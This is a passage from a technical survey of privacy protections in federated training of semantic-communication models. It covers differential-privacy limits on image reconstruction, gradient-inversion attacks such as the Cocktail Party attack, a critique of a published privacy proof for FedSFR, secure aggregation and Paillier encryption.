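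Hayes and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to read the four digits on a car's number plate. There are 10,000 possibilities, so $\kappa = 0.0001$. At $\varepsilon = 4$ the attacker succeeds at most 0.55 per cent of the time. At $\varepsilon = 9.2$ the limit reaches about 100 per cent and no longer constrains the attacker. The same is true at $\varepsilon = 4$ if the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities down to ten.

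For such cases Hayes and colleagues derive a tighter limit from the noise that DP-SGD adds, instead of from $\varepsilon$ alone. They tested it on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 4$, 100 steps and ten candidates, so random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. When each step used 1 per cent of the data, the limit was about 20 per cent and their best attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. When each step used 99 per cent, the limit was 35 per cent and the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time. Two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist reconstruction.

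Their attack computes each candidate's clipped gradient at every step, takes its inner product with the noisy gradient, and adds up the results. If each step uses all the data and every gradient has length $C$, the true candidate scores about $C^2$ per step, while candidates with unrelated gradients score about zero. After $T$ steps the true candidate's total is $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ times the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 10$, that ratio is 1 after 100 steps and 3 after 900.

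This attacker knows every other training record and subtracts their gradients first. A real server knows less, so the limits also hold for it. An attack that searched over pixels without a list of candidates did much worse. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it began to work well only at $\varepsilon$ between 1,000 and 10,000.

The accuracy lost to differential privacy depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Hayes and colleagues measured this loss on CIFAR-10 using a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained privately.

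| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% |
| No privacy | 93.9% |

A DeepJSCC model trained from scratch would probably lose more, because it has no public pretraining and every layer would receive noise.

### Diffusion models against noisy gradients

Diffusion models are built to remove noise, so they may help an attacker overcome the noise that differential privacy adds to gradients. In *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) steer a diffusion model towards an image whose gradient fits the leaked one. The attacker doesn't have to fine-tune the diffusion model or own images like the victim's. The researchers report that the attack still works when the gradient contains a small amount of differentially private noise, and that how well it works depends on the noise level and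 the model under attack.

The result is compatible with the theorem. A diffusion model supplies prior information about what images look like, which can raise $\kappa$, but it can't change the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. A small amount of noise means a large $\varepsilon$. With enough noise, Carletti and colleagues' diffusion model could no longer repair the reconstructions.

### A private version of FedSFR

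Huh, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Feature Reconstruction Aided Federated Learning*, apply differential privacy to FedSFR, in which parties upload either their largest update entries or latent vectors of public images. Huh and colleagues use Laplace noise, which allows $\delta = 0$. A party that uploads update entries adds noise twice:

1. It adds noise of scale $\sigma_1$ to every entry and picks the $S$ entries that now look largest.
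2. It adds fresh noise of scale $\sigma_2$ to the original values of those $S$ entries and uploads them.

A party that uploads latent vectors treats only its encoder's update this way, then runs the public images through the noisy encoder. The encoder's guarantee also covers the vectors, because the party computes them from the noisy encoder and public data.

Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $G$ an upper limit on the sum of the absolute values in an update. For a party that uploads entries, Huh and colleagues derive

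$$\varepsilon = \frac{4SG}{N\sigma_1} + \frac{2SG}{N\sigma_2}$$

For a party that uploads latent vectors, they get exactly half of this, because the encoder has about half of the parameters and they assume it accounts for at most half of $G$.

The proof's second term wrongly assumes that the $S$ selected entries carry at most a fraction $S/N$ of the update's total. These are meant to be the $S$ largest entries, which always carry at least that fraction. If an update has the absolute values 5, 3, 1, 1 and six zeros, the two largest entries carry 8 of the total of 10, but the proof allows for at most 2. The problem is worse in FedSFR because the proof defines the update after the party has set all but its $S$ largest entries to zero, so those entries carry the whole total.

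The first term has a related problem. Huh and colleagues divide the total change by the length of the list, which gives the average change. *Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015), which proves a similar result for choosing the top entries, instead bases the noise on the largest change that one record can cause in any single entry.

Both terms can be repaired with the ordinary rule for Laplace noise. Replacing one record changes the update by at most $2G$ in total, so the full list of noisy entries from step 1 is private with $\varepsilon = 2G/\sigma_1$, and picking the largest of them reveals nothing more. Step 2 costs at most another $2G/\sigma_2$, which gives

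$$\varepsilon = \frac{2G}{\sigma_1} + \frac{2G}{\sigma_2}$$

With equal noise scales and $S/N = 0.2$, this is 3.3 times the published value. A party could also avoid the second term by uploading the noisy values from step 1. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) proves a more general result of this kind and points out that the earlier selection method, which Huh and colleagues use, needs the second round of noise.

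The claimed halving still holds after the repair if each party caps its encoder's update at $G/2$. Without this cap, the encoder could account for nearly all of $G$ in some updates. Huh and colleagues assume the limit $G$, but their training steps don't include clipping to enforce it.

They also report noise scales instead of values of $\varepsilon$, and the main scale, 0.001, can't correspond to a small $\varepsilon$. By their formula, $\varepsilon = 1$ in a single round with $S/N = 0.2$ would require $G$ to be about 0.0008. The 64,000 uploaded entries would average about 0.00000001 each, while the noise added to them would average 0.001 in size, so the model could hardly learn from them. The formula also covers only one round, so the total $\varepsilon$ for a party that takes part in 40 rounds could be 40 times as large.

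The image-quality results are more encouraging. Huh and colleagues compared private FedSFR with private federated averaging on CIFAR-10. To reduce the effect of the noise, their server uses public images to test whether training on the latent vectors has improved the model, and keeps the better version.

Private FedSFR converged faster and more steadily, while ordinary private averaging failed to train properly when the parties' links varied in quality. At a noise scale of 0.001, an idealised version of averaging with more even links reached a final PSNR similar to FedSFR's. At 0.01, every method got worse, but FedSFR did better than averaging. Noise in the choice of entries did more harm than noise in their values. Tests on face photographs showed the same pattern.

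One of these comparisons halves FedSFR's noise so that its $\varepsilon$ matches the baseline's. The values match only for parties that upload latent vectors, and a party that uploaded entries with the halved noise would have twice the baseline's $\varepsilon$.

The experiments by Huh and colleagues show how the noise affects image quality, but not whether it protects any training image, because they did not include a reconstruction attack.

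### Other private systems for semantic communication

*Adaptive Privacy Budget-based Differential Privacy Co-Training for Wireless Semantic Communication* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes the noise level as the model converges and accounts for the effects of the wireless channel. According to Meng and colleagues, the method reduced privacy leakage by 13 per cent and performance loss by 71 per cent compared with leading private training methods. The paper's measurements include PSNR and training loss. However, Huh and colleagues say that the server adds the noise to defend against outsiders. If so, an honest-but-curious server would still receive the updates without noise.

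*A secure and efficient distributed semantic communication system* protects the messages sent while the system is in use, rather than the training data. A device calculates how much noise a chosen $\varepsilon$ requires, subtracts the noise already contributed by the radio channel and the imperfect encoder, and adds only the rest to the transmitted symbols. An eavesdropper closer to the transmitter may receive less channel noise than the device subtracted.

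In tests on text, the system cut the data exchanged for model updates by 35 to 88 per cent and the data sent during use by 60 per cent. These figures don't measure leakage. The privacy noise doesn't cover model updates, which devices upload to a blockchain. Every device keeps a copy, so any of them could attempt gradient leakage.

### What secure aggregation hides

In secure aggregation, each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three parties hold the values 4, −1 and 2. The first and second share the mask 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 5. They send:

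- $4 + 7 + 3 = 14$
- $-1 - 7 + 5 = -3$
- $2 - 3 - 5 = -6$

The server adds these numbers and gets 5, the correct total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols draw masks from a large range and use arithmetic that wraps around at its end, so each masked number looks completely random. The parties repeat this for every entry of the update.

The masks don't fully cancel if a party drops out. If the third party's message never arrives, the other two messages add up to 11 instead of 3. Protocols handle this by having the parties hold pieces of one another's secrets, so that those who remain can help the server remove the leftover masks, which takes another exchange of messages.

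The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 190 for 20 parties to 499,500 for 1,000, although a protocol can limit this by pairing each party with only some of the others. In FedSFR, masking would prevent parties from saving bandwidth by each sending only its own largest entries, because a masked update has no zeros. They would have to agree on which positions to send, or send every entry.

With secure aggregation, the server still sees the sum of the parties' updates. If 20 parties each take one step on 16 images, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of 320 images. If there are two parties, a server that cooperates with one of them can subtract that party's update from the sum to get the other's. Even in a larger group, a successful attack on the sum would reveal the images, though not which party each one came from.

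### How the Cocktail Party attack separates a sum

Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cocktail Party Attack*, compare the sum to recordings of a party at which everyone talks at once. Each microphone picks up a different mixture of the voices, and a method called independent component analysis can separate them. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's weight gradient is likewise a different mixture of the input images. With the mixtures as the rows of a matrix $G$, the attacker looks for an unmixing matrix $U$ that recovers the images:

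$$\hat X = UG$$

Kariyappa and colleagues use three statistical clues instead of SPEAR's exact zeros. Adding independent signals makes the distribution of their values more bell-shaped, so a single image's values should be less bell-shaped than a mixture's. Neighbouring pixels should be similar. The rows of $U$ should point in different directions, or the attack may find the same image several times.

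For 64 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, $U$ has 4,096 entries, while a search over pixels has to find 786,432 values. The table uses LPIPS to compare the attack with Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. A lower LPIPS score means the reconstruction is closer to the original.

| Network and images | Batch size | Gradient matching | Cocktail Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer fully connected, 64×64 pixels | 8 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
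| Two-layer fully connected, 64×64 pixels | 64 | 0.620 | 0.217 |
| Two-layer fully connected, 64×64 pixels | 256 | 0.720 | 0.388 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 32 | 0.536 | 0.483 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 256 | 0.652 | 0.495 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1,024 | Out of memory | 0.509 |

On VGG-16, the attack recovers images from the features entering a fully connected layer, as SPEAR did. The networks were trained and the server was honest. On CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller, the advantage was gone by a batch size of 256.

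The attack can't separate more images than the layer has neurons, so a sum over 320 images would be safe from it in a layer of 256 neurons, but not in one of 4,096. Local steps may help less than expected if the fully connected layer comes first in the network, because every plain gradient step adds another mixture of the same images, and the total update is still a mixture of them. However, Kariyappa and colleagues tested only single gradients. A purely convolutional DeepJSCC model has no layer that the attack could use directly.

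They conclude that aggregation alone gives no meaningful privacy, and recommend differential privacy. For a batch of eight, adding noise at a level of 0.001 to gradients scaled to length 1 raised LPIPS to about 0.72 for both their own attack and gradient matching. They list the corresponding $\varepsilon$ as 607, which matches a formula that holds only for small $\varepsilon$, and the true value is higher. The noise stopped both attacks, but an $\varepsilon$ this large provides no useful guarantee against better ones.

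### Adding up encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute with numbers it can't read. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. A toy version, with the scheme's random factor left out, encrypts $m$ as $1 + 15m$ and keeps only the remainder after division by 225. In this version, 2 and 3 become 31 and 46. Multiplying 31 by 46 gives 1,426, which leaves a remainder of 76. This is the encryption of 5, because $76 = 1 + 15 \times 5$.

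In *Synchronizing LLM-based semantic knowledge bases via secure federated fine-tuning in semantic communication*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) use Paillier encryption for a language model that 100 parties fine-tune together. The server combines the encrypted updates and returns the result, which the parties decrypt. Unlike in secure aggregation, the server doesn't see even the sum of the updates. But all parties share one private key, so the scheme fails if any of them cooperates with the server.

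Encryption makes updates much larger. With a common key size, each encrypted number takes 4,096 bits instead of 32, so an update of 320,000 entries would grow from 1.3 to 164 megabytes unless several numbers were packed together. Li and colleagues therefore encrypt only the added weights in the last attention layer. Averaged over four language tasks, their system kept 98.4 per cent of the performance of ordinary federated fine-tuning, but it took much longer to run and sent more data.

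An eavesdropper or the server can still read the updates of all the other layers, and DAGER recovers text from the gradients of the first layers. Li and colleagues argue that the last layer holds the most important semantic information, but that doesn't make its gradient the most revealing. The small size of the added weight matrices may hinder an attack like DAGER more than the encryption does. Li and colleagues report no reconstruction attack on the system.

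FedSFR could not adopt this scheme unchanged. Its server trains the averaged model further on latent vectors, so it needs to read the weights.

### Combining the two

Secure aggregation lets parties get the same differential privacy with less noise. Suppose the sum of 20 parties' clipped gradients needs noise with a standard deviation of $4.8C$. If the server can read each upload, every party has to add that much, and the noise in the sum grows to $\sqrt{20} \times 4.8C$, or about $21C$. If the server sees only the sum, each party can add about $1.1C$, and the model trains with a total of $4.8C$, less than a quarter as much noise.

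This saving makes the guarantee depend on the other parties. If five of the 20 drop out, the total noise falls to about $4.2C$. Parties that cooperate with the server can have the same effect by subtracting their own noise. To allow for five such losses, each party would have to add about $1.2C$ from the start.

*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) combines differential privacy with secure aggregation by having each party add Laplace noise, matched to its own clipping limits, before aggregation. Each party sets a separate limit for each layer from the median length of its examples' gradients, so the noise shrinks as the gradients do. On a regression task, this gave lower error and faster training than fixed limits, and it reached the same accuracy with a smaller $\varepsilon$. Because the median depends on the private data, a strict privacy guarantee has to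 account for what the changing limits reveal.
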